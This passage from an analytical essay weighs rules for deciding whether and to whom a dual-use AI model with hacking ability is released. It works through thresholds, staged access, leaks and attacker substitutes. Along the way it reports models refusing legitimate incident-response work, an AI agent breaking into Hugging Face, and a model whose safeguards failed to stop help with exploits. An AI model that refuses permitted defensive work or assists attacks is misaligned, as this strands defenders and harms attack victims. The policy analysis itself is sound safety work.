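Huemer objects to the strict form because almost nothing has a probability of zero. If any chance of breaking an absolute rule were enough to forbid an action, he argues, nearly every action would be forbidden. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) gives the example of a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache. The drive carries a minute chance of killing someone, so if avoiding deaths has strict priority over avoiding headaches, the drive is forbidden.

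A developer would face the same problem with withholding. Thieves could steal a model kept only on the developer's own servers, so the strict form might require the developer to delete the model or never train it.

The strict form is also extremely sensitive to unreliable opinions. Stefánsson (2024) imagines a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown. Its health experts agree that without one, the number of patients in intensive care would stay at least one below the number the government considers catastrophic, so it is about to stay open for the economic gain. Then the expert it trusts least predicts one more patient, which would reach that number. The government thinks he is probably wrong, but because he might be right, no economic gain can now justify staying open. Stefánsson argues that making the threshold vague doesn't help much, because the rule may then rank A above B, B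 above C and C above A, or forbid every option.

Ignoring small differences in risk has a similar flaw, as he proves in an earlier paper. Suppose a developer ignores differences of less than 0.05 percentage points and has three options with risks of 0.05%, 0.09% and 0.13%, where the riskier options bring more benefit. The developer prefers the 0.09% option to the 0.05% one, and the 0.13% option to the 0.09% one. But the gap between 0.05% and 0.13% is too big to ignore, so it also prefers the 0.05% option to the 0.13% one.

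Another response is to disregard any outcome whose probability is low enough. Lee-Stronach (2017) argues in *Moral priorities under risk* that lexical priorities can give satisfactory guidance this way, and Martin Smith develops the idea. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. Smith imagines taking one pill from a pile of 10 million, ten of them poisoned and the rest painkillers, under a rule to ignore any risk below 1 in 5 million. If poisoning is one outcome, its chance is 1 in a million, which is too high to ignore. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a chance of 1 in 10 million, which is low enough to ignore, so the rule disregards all ten.

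The release decision has the same weakness if analysts test each type of attack separately. State C could consist of ten different attacks, such as attacks on the power grid, hospitals and payment systems, each with a 0.1% chance. None exceeds the cap alone, but together they make up the full 1%. Applying the cap to the combined probability of all attacks above the line fixes this.

Smith's own remedy is to judge whether an outcome is negligible by how much explanation it would need. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver needs a special explanation, such as failed brakes. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains some needs no special explanation, however large the pile, so nobody may ignore that outcome. By this standard, a catastrophic attack by a criminal using a public model might be hard to dismiss, whereas one through a carefully vetted hospital would need some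 unusual failure. The test is attractive as a check on probability estimates that nobody trusts. But experts could easily disagree about what is normal for a technology this new, and developers have an incentive to classify disasters involving their own models as abnormal.

### Catastrophes that defence prevents

So far the calculations have counted only the catastrophes that a release causes. But the strict form, as Stefánsson states it, minimises the overall probability of catastrophe, including from attacks that would happen without the release. If defenders can use the model to prevent some of those attacks, the first comparison should include that reduction in risk as well as the risk the release adds.

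Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 0.5%, and defenders with access to the model would cut it to 0.2%. If the release also adds *x* percentage points of risk, the total still falls as long as *x* is less than 0.3. For example, adding 0.1 points brings the total to 0.3%. Under the strict form, the developer would then have to release the model, even if this greatly increased ordinary fraud.

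This also changes how the strict form treats the one-in-a-million risk. If restricted access reduces the existing chance of catastrophe only from 0.5% to 0.49%, it still prevents a hundred times as much risk as it adds, so the strict form ranks it above withholding. Public access in the worked example can't be justified this way, because it adds one percentage point of risk, which is more than the entire existing risk.

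A cap on the risk of catastrophe needs more careful wording once it accounts for AI's help to defenders. If it limits only the added risk to 0.1%, it excludes a release that adds 0.2 percentage points of risk by helping attackers and removes 0.3 by helping defenders, although that release makes catastrophe less likely. If it limits the total risk to 0.1%, no option passes, including withholding the model. A better cap rejects only options that raise the total risk by more than 0.1 percentage points compared with withholding.

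Counting averted catastrophes also has a drawback, because a developer that wants to release a model can then claim a small defensive effect as easily as a critic can claim a small added risk, and nobody can measure either. Stefánsson's 2018 paper suggests how to reason without exact figures. He discusses solar geoengineering, deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, which might prevent a climate catastrophe or cause an unforeseen one. A decision-maker may have good reasons to think that one change in likelihood is larger than the other without being able to quantify either. Having such reasons is a reasonable standard for a release too, provided the developer states them.

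In cybersecurity, the reasons can be fairly specific. Suppose 0.3 points of the existing 0.5% risk come from flaws in widely used software and 0.2 points from old industrial equipment that nobody can patch quickly. Giving the main software vendors early access could remove most of the 0.3 points. If only half of the patches reached critical users before an attack, the reduction would be about 0.15 points, leaving correspondingly less room for added risk. The slow patching after Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers suggests this is a real possibility.

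The added risk may also be smaller for catastrophes than for everyday crime. Hostile states are probably the attackers most able to cause $100 billion of damage, and Saxe's argument that skilled attackers gain little from AI applies best to them. Better defences would still protect against them. But this argument could be much weaker if a model gave many less skilled groups the abilities of a hostile state.

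These conditions mostly favour restricted access over both alternatives. The software vendors and infrastructure operators who can prevent a catastrophe are a fairly small group, and a developer can give them the model without giving it to everyone. Public access could prevent further catastrophes only by reaching defenders outside that group, and many of them, such as small utilities, are the slowest to adopt new tools. If attackers will get an equivalent model within months anyway, the case for early access is stronger because the existing risk is about to rise.

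The same argument is harder to make in biology. Defenders have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time, and they may not know what to defend against until a new pathogen appears. A model that helps both sides equally in the laboratory could therefore add risk immediately and reduce it only years later. The defensive work that benefits from the model, such as vaccine design, happens mostly in specialist laboratories, so giving access only to them would preserve much of the benefit.

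Natural pandemics complicate this, because they are an existing risk that a model could reduce. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least a million people, and that faster vaccine development would cut it to 1.8%. A release could then add up to 0.2 percentage points of risk from engineered pathogens without raising the total. But an engineered pathogen might kill hundreds of times as many people as a natural one, and lexical priority treats the two as equally bad if both pass the million-death threshold. Steel and Bartha's extension of the rule to several catastrophes, as Stefánsson describes it, also assumes that they are equally bad. Raising the threshold to a billion deaths would separate the two, but the first comparison would then leave out most of the benefit against natural pandemics, because it would count only reductions in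 the very worst outbreaks.

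## Setting separate thresholds for attack and defence

Under separate thresholds, a developer cannot offset the harm a model prevents against the harm it causes, whether the harm is a catastrophe or any other type. The developer sets a ceiling on expected added harm and rejects any release option above it, no matter how much harm the option averts. It then judges the help to defenders separately. It may require averted harm to reach a minimum (a floor), or it may use averted harm only to choose among the options under the ceiling.

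### A ceiling and a floor

Suppose the worked example has a ceiling of $5 billion a year on expected added harm and a floor of $4 billion a year on expected averted harm. Public access averts $30.0 billion, which meets the floor, but it adds $23.7 billion, which exceeds the ceiling. Restricted access adds $2.01 billion and averts $5.2 billion, so it passes both tests. Withholding averts nothing and can't meet the floor, so the developer treats it as the default when every release option fails.

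| Ceiling on added harm | Public access | Restricted access | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Passes | Passes | Public access, which has the higher net benefit |
| $5 billion | Fails | Passes | Restricted access |
| $1 billion | Fails | Fails | Withholding |

Any ceiling between $2.01 billion and $23.7 billion leads to restricted access. This makes the decision much less sensitive to errors than the one from subtraction, which a 15% error in added harm could reverse. If every estimate of added harm were too low by a factor of 2.4, the size of the correction to the $67.9 billion figure, restricted access would add about $4.8 billion in harm and still pass. The same error would push an option that starts close to the ceiling over it.

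A ceiling on expected harm also blocks releases that a cap on the chance of catastrophe would allow. If state C were impossible and its 1% probability were added to state B's, public access would still add $18 billion a year in harm from ordinary crime.

Separate thresholds weigh added and averted harm inconsistently. Above the ceiling on added harm, no amount of averted harm can justify a release, so one that adds $5.1 billion and averts $500 billion fails. Below the ceiling, extra added harm doesn't count against a release. One that adds $4.9 billion and averts $4.1 billion passes both tests, although it leaves the world $0.8 billion worse off. Setting the floor on averted harm at least as high as the ceiling would prevent this, but a floor also blocks harmless releases that help defenders only a little, such as one that adds nothing and averts $3.9 billion. It is better to drop the floor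 and pick the option with the highest net benefit among those under the ceiling.

### Limits on harm and limits on ability

A ceiling of $5 billion is a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. In American aviation, for instance, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead, levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards.

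*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares thresholds based on risk with thresholds based on a model's abilities. Risk thresholds are more principled because they concern what society cares about. A model's ability is only a proxy for harm, which also depends on how many attackers there are, whether they can get the model and how well prepared their targets are. But developers can measure ability fairly reliably, and nobody can yet do the same for risk. This is because there is little data from past incidents, and companies know what their models can do while governments know more about the attackers.

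They therefore recommend using a risk limit indirectly, to set a capability threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then works out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer adds safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the developer mainly relies on when deciding whether to release the model.

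Even then, Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them until the estimates improve. A company that exceeded a threshold could have to tell its board or a regulator, either of which might have a veto, or commission further tests from outsiders. This is sensible because the estimates are still so uncertain. In the SaferAI study, the range for one ransomware scenario spans a factor of about 200. With a range that wide, the result of a strict rule would often depend on which end the analyst reported.

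A limit that only informs the release decision is easy to ignore. One argument for risk thresholds is that a company that sets its limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. A company that may override its limit can still do that, though it has to tell its board or regulator. Requiring that notice and allowing a veto keeps most of the benefit of a fixed limit, but a promise to take the limit into account keeps very little.

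Capability thresholds have their own problems, including vagueness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a threshold for hacking ability that refers to "material uplift" without saying how much uplift is material. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a more exact threshold. A model reaches its lowest trigger by completing the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network at least once, within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and a number of attempts that the tester sets in advance.

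One lucky run can still decide the result. The researchers try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero as soon as a model succeeds once. Performance also improved by up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that never finishes the attack in the test might do so for a criminal with a larger budget.

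Outsiders can repeat this test, and its result doesn't depend on any estimate of the cost of cybercrime. The researchers say it should trigger scrutiny and safeguards, not serve as a release rule. The test records only whether a model can break into a network, so a developer that relied on it alone would give defenders' gains no weight without having decided to.

### The British limits

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has long set an upper limit on risk and used cost-benefit reasoning below it. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions.

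| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Stop the activity or reduce the risk, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | Make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further |

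In the tolerable region, a company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. British courts set this test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949 but never defined "grossly". As a rule of thumb, HSE inspectors of nuclear sites start by treating a cost as grossly disproportionate if it is more than 3 times the benefit for risks to workers, 2 times for low risks to the public and 10 times for high ones.

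HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. If each death is valued at about £1.3 million, the expected cost of the deaths and injuries over the plant's 25 years is £9,283. If spending can be up to 10 times that amount, it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. The checklist also says that cost-benefit analysis alone can't justify an intolerable risk.

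The disproportion factor works like the harm weight. If restricting access is the safety measure and lost defence is its downside, the turning points are the same as with subtraction (1.14 and 2.59). A developer using a factor of 2 must restrict access but need not withhold the model, while one using a factor of 10 must withhold it.

This application stretches the British rules, because HSE's checklist counts only a company's own costs, such as new equipment. Restricting a model mainly harms the hospitals and firms that would have used it to protect themselves. When a measure moves risk onto other people, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* says the company should subtract the added risk from the measure's benefits, to the extent that the company controls that risk. For example, storing a chemical in drums instead of one large tank protects the neighbours but endangers the workers who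 change the drums.

If lost defence counts as risk moved onto others, restricting access in the worked example removes $21.69 billion of harm and creates $24.8 billion. The safety benefit of restriction is then negative, and no disproportion factor can make it compulsory. Whether the British approach leads to restricted or public access therefore depends on whether a developer controls the harm from an attack that its model would have helped to stop. A chemical company clearly controls how its own workers handle drums, but a developer controls who gets its model and not whether a hospital would have used it well, so the case for subtracting the full $24.8 billion is weaker.

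The upper limit matters less in Britain than the table suggests. HSE writes that "these limits rarely bite". In 1999–2000, the yearly death rate in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was about 1 in 13,000, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE also calls its figures guidelines and allows exceptions, such as rescuers who briefly face very high risks. In practice, weighing costs and benefits settles most cases, and the limit serves as a backstop. A $5 billion ceiling on AI releases would be much more restrictive, since it would by itself rule out public access in the worked example.

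The British figures also fit AI badly. Attacks that killed 60 of Britain's roughly 68 million people each year would expose each person to an annual risk below 1 in a million, which is broadly acceptable under the individual limit. HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It treats 50 or more deaths in one event as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If the attack in state C killed 50 people, its 1% probability would be 50 times too high under both restricted and public access. But HSE developed that criterion for single industrial sites and warns that it may not suit very different risks.

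There is also no standard figure to borrow from other industries. According to Koessler and colleagues, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### Why a regulator might ignore defensive claims

In the tolerable region, British inspectors consider a company's claims about costs and benefits case by case. A regulator might refuse to do that for claims about a model's defensive value because they are hard to check. An outside laboratory can test whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but it can't test a claim of $30 billion in averted harm the same way because, as with the Firefox fixes, the figure depends on attacks that never happened.

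The contrast is less sharp for the estimates that decide between release options. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that an auditor would need data on how often vetting fails, how often users get past monitoring and how often thieves take over accounts, and that some of this data may not be public. Restricted access meets the $5 billion ceiling only because the developer claims that its vetting works. A regulator that gives no credit for defensive benefits because nobody can verify them should be equally strict about claims that safeguards reduce added harm.

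Defensive claims are also easy to inflate. Suppose public access would avert $26 billion a year but the developer reports $30 billion. Subtracting the added harm then gives a net benefit of $6.3 billion instead of $2.3 billion, which puts public access ahead of restricted access at $3.19 billion. Exaggerating the benefit would not get public access under the $5 billion ceiling on added harm, because the developer would have to hide almost four-fifths of that harm.

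Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds give companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. A ceiling doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, but it limits the cheating to one number. They suggest having different assessors, including outsiders, estimate different steps of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total. A regulator could split estimates of averted harm in the same way, with one assessor for fixes and another for their installation. That would make defensive claims more credible, though not fully verifiable.

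The benefits may also arrive too late. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats release as a game between a developer, a defender and an adversary, using AI models from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. In this game, when both sides become equally more capable, attacks intensify and the defender is no better off, because defence takes more steps than attack. The finding depends on how the game represents those steps, but it is consistent with the slow patching that followed Anthropic's reports to open-source maintainers.

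Applying a ceiling still requires assumptions about defenders, because added harm depends on how quickly they adopt the model. The $23.7 billion figure assumes a 60% chance of quick adoption. A regulator that wants to give no credit for quick adoption should use the slow case throughout, which raises expected added harm to $35.7 billion for public access and $3.21 billion for restricted access. The decision would stay the same at a $5 billion ceiling, but at $3 billion it would change from restricted access to withholding.

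### The cost of ignoring defence

One objection is that a developer following this rule will withhold models whose release would reduce total harm. In the worked example, a developer with a $1 billion ceiling gives up a net benefit of $3.19 billion a year under restricted access.

Withholding an AI system can also leave defenders behind. In Commey's model, if a system is equally useful to two groups, the gap between them under restriction is its usefulness times the difference in their chances of having found a substitute. At his illustrative rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 61% chance of finding one within a year and a defender has a 50% chance, so restriction leaves the attacker ahead by 11% of the system's usefulness. Commey adds that release can narrow such a gap and still raise total risk, because it also makes opportunists more capable.

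Ignoring defence is hardest to justify for common cybercrimes. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attributes about 73% of its $67.9 billion figure for added harm to phishing, email fraud and ordinary malicious software. The researchers think defensive AI is most mature there, because large technology companies see patterns across millions of attacks, though they say this is their judgement, not a measurement. They call a matching model of defensive uplift "necessary work, not an optional extension". In biology, where defence is slower, a regulator loses less by ignoring it.

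Benefits to defenders also affect the choice of ceiling. In the worked example, a regulator that sets the ceiling at $5 billion rather than $1 billion allows restricted access, presumably because it thinks averting $5.2 billion of harm is worth adding $2.01 billion. Koessler and colleagues write that guidance to ignore benefits above a limit seems to be about applying the limit, and that whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits, with greater benefits justifying a looser threshold. They also accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggest is too loose, because the capability is so useful.

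The British limits have a similar history. HSE defends the 1-in-a-million boundary partly by pointing out that electricity kills people at about that rate and saves many more. Its criterion for 50 deaths goes back to the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers judged the risk from those installations just tolerable after improvements, and they very probably considered what the installations were for.

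If a regulator considers benefits only when setting the ceiling, it can estimate them once, in public, before any particular model is waiting for approval. A developer with a product to sell then has less influence over the estimate. But the ceiling reflects the defensive value of a typical model at the time. If models later avert ten times as much harm, the old ceiling will block releases that its designers would have wanted to allow. The regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the benefits it assumed and revising them on fixed dates, but not for individual releases.

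It could also give partial credit. A release option would pass if

added harm − *c* × averted harm ≤ ceiling

where *c* is the share of claimed averted harm that the regulator accepts. At *c* = 0, defence gets no credit. At *c* = 1, the ceiling applies to net harm. In the worked example, public access gets under a $5 billion ceiling only if the regulator accepts at least 62% of the claimed benefit. Restricted access gets under a $1 billion ceiling at about 19%.

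The share credited could depend on the evidence. Under restricted access, the developer can require vetted users to report which flaws they fixed and how many machines have the patch, and these reports justify at least some credit. Members of the public have no reason to report anything, so claims about millions of unknown defenders deserve a much larger discount. For example, with 30% credit under restricted access and 10% under public access, a $1 billion ceiling would allow restricted access at $0.45 billion and still exclude public access at $20.7 billion.

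## Applying the rules to who gets access and when

When a developer releases a model publicly, attackers and defenders get it on the same day, so the developer has to accept or reject both kinds of uplift together. Restricted access makes the two less closely tied. In the worked example, public access averts $1.27 of expected harm for every dollar of harm it adds, and restricted access averts $2.59. Staged access gives defenders the model first and everyone else later, so the defensive uplift starts before the offensive uplift. The same aggregation rules apply, but the developer has more options to compare.

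*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access and distinguishes three approaches: promoting access, managing it and denying it by default. It also sorts defenders into types, including "keystone" defenders and critical organisations with immature security. The vetted group can vary widely in size. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts a small closed circle with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that verifies users' identities. OpenAI has described expanding it to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

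### A race between patches and exploits

In the release game in *The Oracle's Gambit*, the developer moves first and chooses how many rounds the defender gets exclusive access to the new model. Each round is about a week. The developer can choose from zero rounds (public release) to 48, or an embargo that keeps the model from both sides. During the exclusive period, the attacker uses the previous model.

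The attacker and defender then race over one or more software flaws, and each takes one action per round. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week, causing damage proportional to the share of users without the patch. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also derive an exploit from it.

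Each action succeeds with a probability that depends on the model. To estimate these probabilities, the researchers asked a panel of five security experts simulated by GPT-5.1 to rate five AI models based on their published test results. For Mythos Preview, the panel's average estimate of the chance of success per round was 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for writing an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it.

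A step with a 25% chance of success per round takes four rounds on average, so adding up the average rounds for each side's steps shows who is likely to finish first. The table leaves out exploits that attackers derive from patches.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready after | Patch shipped after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
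| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model increases the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender 1.5 weeks ahead.

The full game gives a similar result. Its unit of damage is one week of attacks on a flaw that nobody has patched. When both sides advance together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the defender's score rises only from −13.79 to −13.22. If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, the score rises to −9.47.

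The developer's payoff is the defender's score minus a penalty of 0.05 for each week that the developer keeps the model from the attacker. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the best delay is 24 weeks. Compared with public release, this delay raises the defender's score by 3.48 and carries a penalty of 1.2.

The researchers tested this result by randomly varying the panel's estimates, with 150 draws for each step from one model to the next and a single flaw.

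| Step | Draws in which early access for defenders is best | Median window | Attacks averted compared with public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 87% | 25 rounds | 41% |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 rounds | 32% |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 rounds | 14% |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 rounds | 23% |

The draws reflect disagreement among five personas of one AI model, so these percentages are not the probability that early access is the right policy. In the SaferAI study, simulated experts differed a lot from human ones on some questions. The researchers also drew each ability independently, although a panel that overrates a model's exploits probably overrates its patches too.

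### The rule inside the game

The developer's payoff is a version of subtraction with a harm weight of 1, because it counts total expected damage and treats damage the release causes the same as damage it fails to prevent. It is also risk-neutral. Its only worst-case assumption is that the attacker always plays the strategy that hurts the defender most, which applies maximin to the opponent's choices and not to the state of the world. Since a week of attacks on an unpatched flaw always does the same damage, the game has nothing like state C. A developer that follows CVaR or caps the chance of catastrophe therefore can't take its answer from this game.

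The delay cost is harder to interpret. It could stand for the developer's lost revenue or for benefits that the public has to wait for, and these deserve different weights. The researchers couldn't estimate it from public data, so they chose a value in the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. Early access remained the best choice for the Mythos Preview step at every cost they tried, but the length of the window depends on the value chosen. They expect a developer that bears the cost of delay to choose a shorter window than would be best for society. Commey points out that a developer could also choose too long a window, because restricted access protects its subscription revenue and its control over the market.

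With its illustrative starting values, his own model also favours early access for defenders, but with a window of 1.72 years. He warns against treating that as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he imposed. The two models' windows therefore differ in length by a factor of four to seven.

### How much the assumptions matter

In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Real criminals gain less, because much of a victim's loss, such as the cost of recovering from ransomware, never reaches them. They also have expenses, so they would skip some attacks that the game includes. The researchers therefore treat their damage figures as an upper bound. The zero-sum assumption probably exaggerates the benefit of early access without reversing it.

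Under full observability, each side can see the other's progress, so the defender can work first on the flaw the attacker is about to exploit and ship the patch when the attacker is least able to copy it. Real vendors can do neither. The researchers argue that this assumption overstates the defender's strength but doesn't change the release decision, because the protection comes from the gap in ability. Their argument is reasonable for the direction of the result, but the size of the gain and the best window could both change.

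The number of flaws matters more. Going from one flaw to two doubles the best window for Mythos Preview, from 12 rounds to 24, and the researchers stop at three because the calculation grows too quickly. Mozilla alone had 271 to fix. A vendor with a long queue might need a much longer window, although it could work on many flaws at once, which the game doesn't allow.

The game also assumes that nothing leaks, and that the attacker gets the new model on the day the window closes and has no equivalent before then.

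### Staged access in the worked example

Suppose the developer restricts access for six months and then opens it to the public. If the restricted period doesn't affect what happens later, the first year is worth the average of the two options, (3.19 + 6.30) / 2 = $4.7 billion. Immediate public access is worth $6.3 billion, so under the subtraction rule the restricted period is worthwhile only if it improves the period that follows.

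Staged access could match the value of immediate release by giving vendors time to fix flaws and by making quick adoption more likely. The two are worth the same if the chance of quick adoption rises from 60% to about 67% by the time of public release. At 75%, staged access is worth $8.1 billion in the first year. The rise to 67% is a fairly small improvement to expect in six months, though organisations outside the vetted group may not use the time to prepare.

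The other rules are harder to satisfy. Even with a 75% chance of quick adoption, public access would add $20.7 billion of expected harm a year, about four times the $5 billion ceiling. The catastrophic attack would still have a 1% chance, ten times the cap of 1 in 1,000. Under these rules, the window can lead to public access only if it makes the attack much less likely, or if attackers get equally good models elsewhere, which reduces the marginal risk. A developer with strict limits would mostly be waiting for competitors to release such models. If every attacker found substitutes at the rate that Commey assumes for sophisticated ones, the marginal harm would fall below the ceiling after about 1.6 years, and the marginal chance of catastrophe would fall below the cap after about 2.4 years.

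### What happened when defenders went first

Anthropic's Project Glasswing provides some evidence. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 American participants with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to those firms, the participants more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

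Attackers learn from published flaws, so more disclosures could have helped them, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change relative to large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the participants disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, because the participants were disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using.

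This is decent evidence that early access increased defensive uplift without a large increase in attacks, but much weaker evidence that it averted harm. Mosk's results suggest that *p*₀, the chance that attackers would have exploited a flaw if nobody had fixed it, was low for most of the extra flaws, at least in the short run. He expects any reduction in attacks on undisclosed flaws to take longer, because attackers had largely developed the exploits they used in 2026 before the launch. The counts are small, so they can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. He also doesn't observe whether users installed the patches.

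### Leaked access

The separation fails if attackers get into the restricted group. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a few people in a private Discord chat reportedly reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's practices. They reportedly hadn't used it for attacks, but still had access more than two weeks later.

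If leaks multiply the added harm from restricted access by a factor *m* in every state of the worked example, the expected net benefit is $5.2 billion − $2.01 billion × *m*, which reaches zero when *m* is about 2.6. At that point restricted access adds $5.2 billion in harm, or 22% of the harm from public access, instead of the assumed 8.5%.

Leaks can also be all-or-nothing. In a full leak, attackers do as much harm all year as they would under public access, while the vetted defenders still avert only $5.2 billion. The table shows how much of either kind of leak it takes for withholding to rank above restricted access under each rule.

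| Rule | Multiple of the assumed added harm | Yearly chance of a full leak |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, harm weight 1 | 2.6 | 15% |
| Subtraction, harm weight 2 | 1.3 | 3% |
| Blend with 10% weight on the worst 5% of cases | 2.0 | 4.5% |
| $5 billion ceiling on expected added harm | 2.5 | 14% |
| Cap of 1 in 1,000 on attacks costing $100 billion | 2.6 | 10% |
| Minimax regret | 1.4 | Any chance at all |

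Maximin is left out because it leads to withholding even without leaks. Under minimax regret, the full-leak case determines the result once an analyst lists it as possible.

The Discord incident was far from a full leak in this sense, since a handful of curious users do much less harm than a public release. Theft of the model's weights could be worse than a public release. If thieves published the weights and the harm were twice that of public access, the ratio in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which is equivalent to subtraction with a harm weight of 1, would allow at most a 7% chance of theft.

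David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access, and that each addition to the group made one more likely. Each new member should therefore avert at least as much harm as its access is expected to add through leaks. At a harm weight of 1, an organisation that adds a 0.1% yearly chance of a full leak has to avert at least 0.001 × $21.7 billion, or about $22 million, of harm a year. A major browser vendor could plausibly do that. A regional hospital with weaker security might add a 1% chance and would have to avert $217 million a year.

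A developer that discovers a full leak should also reconsider restricting access. The harm that public access would add will happen anyway, and public access would avert $24.8 billion more than restricted access. This doesn't apply to a leak to only one spy agency, because public access would still help every other attacker.

### Substitutes for attackers

Attackers don't need the restricted model if they can download one that is almost as good. Open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If that lag persists, the 24-week window in *The Oracle's Gambit* would end at about the time an equivalent open model appeared. Keeping the model private for longer would mostly delay defenders.

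The lag seems to be longer for writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a test of that skill, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and the open model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, according to Mosk. Kimi K3, a newer open model, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models in tests by the British and American AI institutes, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with exploits. A developer should therefore set the window by how soon attackers can match the skill it is worried about, not by general test scores.

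Commey gives a formula for the chance that vetted defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before public release:

chance = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders deploy protection, *λ* is again the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and *τ* is the length of the window in years. With his illustrative rates of 2.5 and 0.95 a year, the chance is about 40% for a 12-week window and 58% for a 24-week window. No window length raises it above 72%. If defenders need two years on average to deploy protection (*μ* = 0.5), the 24-week figure falls to 17%. He recommends tying the end of the window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, since reaching a fixed date is little evidence that anyone is safer.

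### Defenders outside the group

Restricted access also gives some defenders a model that others can't use. This is Baloo and Saxe's main objection to restrictions. The developer doesn't always choose who is excluded. After an American export order in June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access to Mythos, while some early testers such as Cisco kept theirs, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

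Safeguards can block defenders too. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. Commey recounts that the models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, and that the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A small hospital probably wouldn't have such a substitute or the skill to run one.

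Restricted access may improve the security even of companies that never see the model. Independent researchers who are paid for finding flaws had no access to Mythos Preview, and those who had specialised in the participants' software now had to compete with it. Mosk estimates that after the launch, a researcher who had worked only on that software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many as before in the software of other non-Chinese vendors. Part of the decline may be due to an earlier trend.

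Attackers blocked by vetted companies can also turn to less protected organisations, and if some do, the estimate of $5.2 billion in averted harm is too high. In the worked example, restricted access remains better than withholding until about 61% of that harm moves elsewhere. Mosk's data can't show how much moves, because they record which flaws attackers used and not what the victims lost. A government responsible for the excluded organisations has reason to demand an estimate of the share that moves before it accepts a developer's estimate of averted harm.

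## Which rules AI developers use

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe in words how they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. None of the frameworks discussed here gives a harm weight, a maximum probability of catastrophe or an estimate of the harm that defenders would prevent, but their wording fits some aggregation rules much better than others. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each faced a release decision that tested its framework.

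### OpenAI's cap without a number

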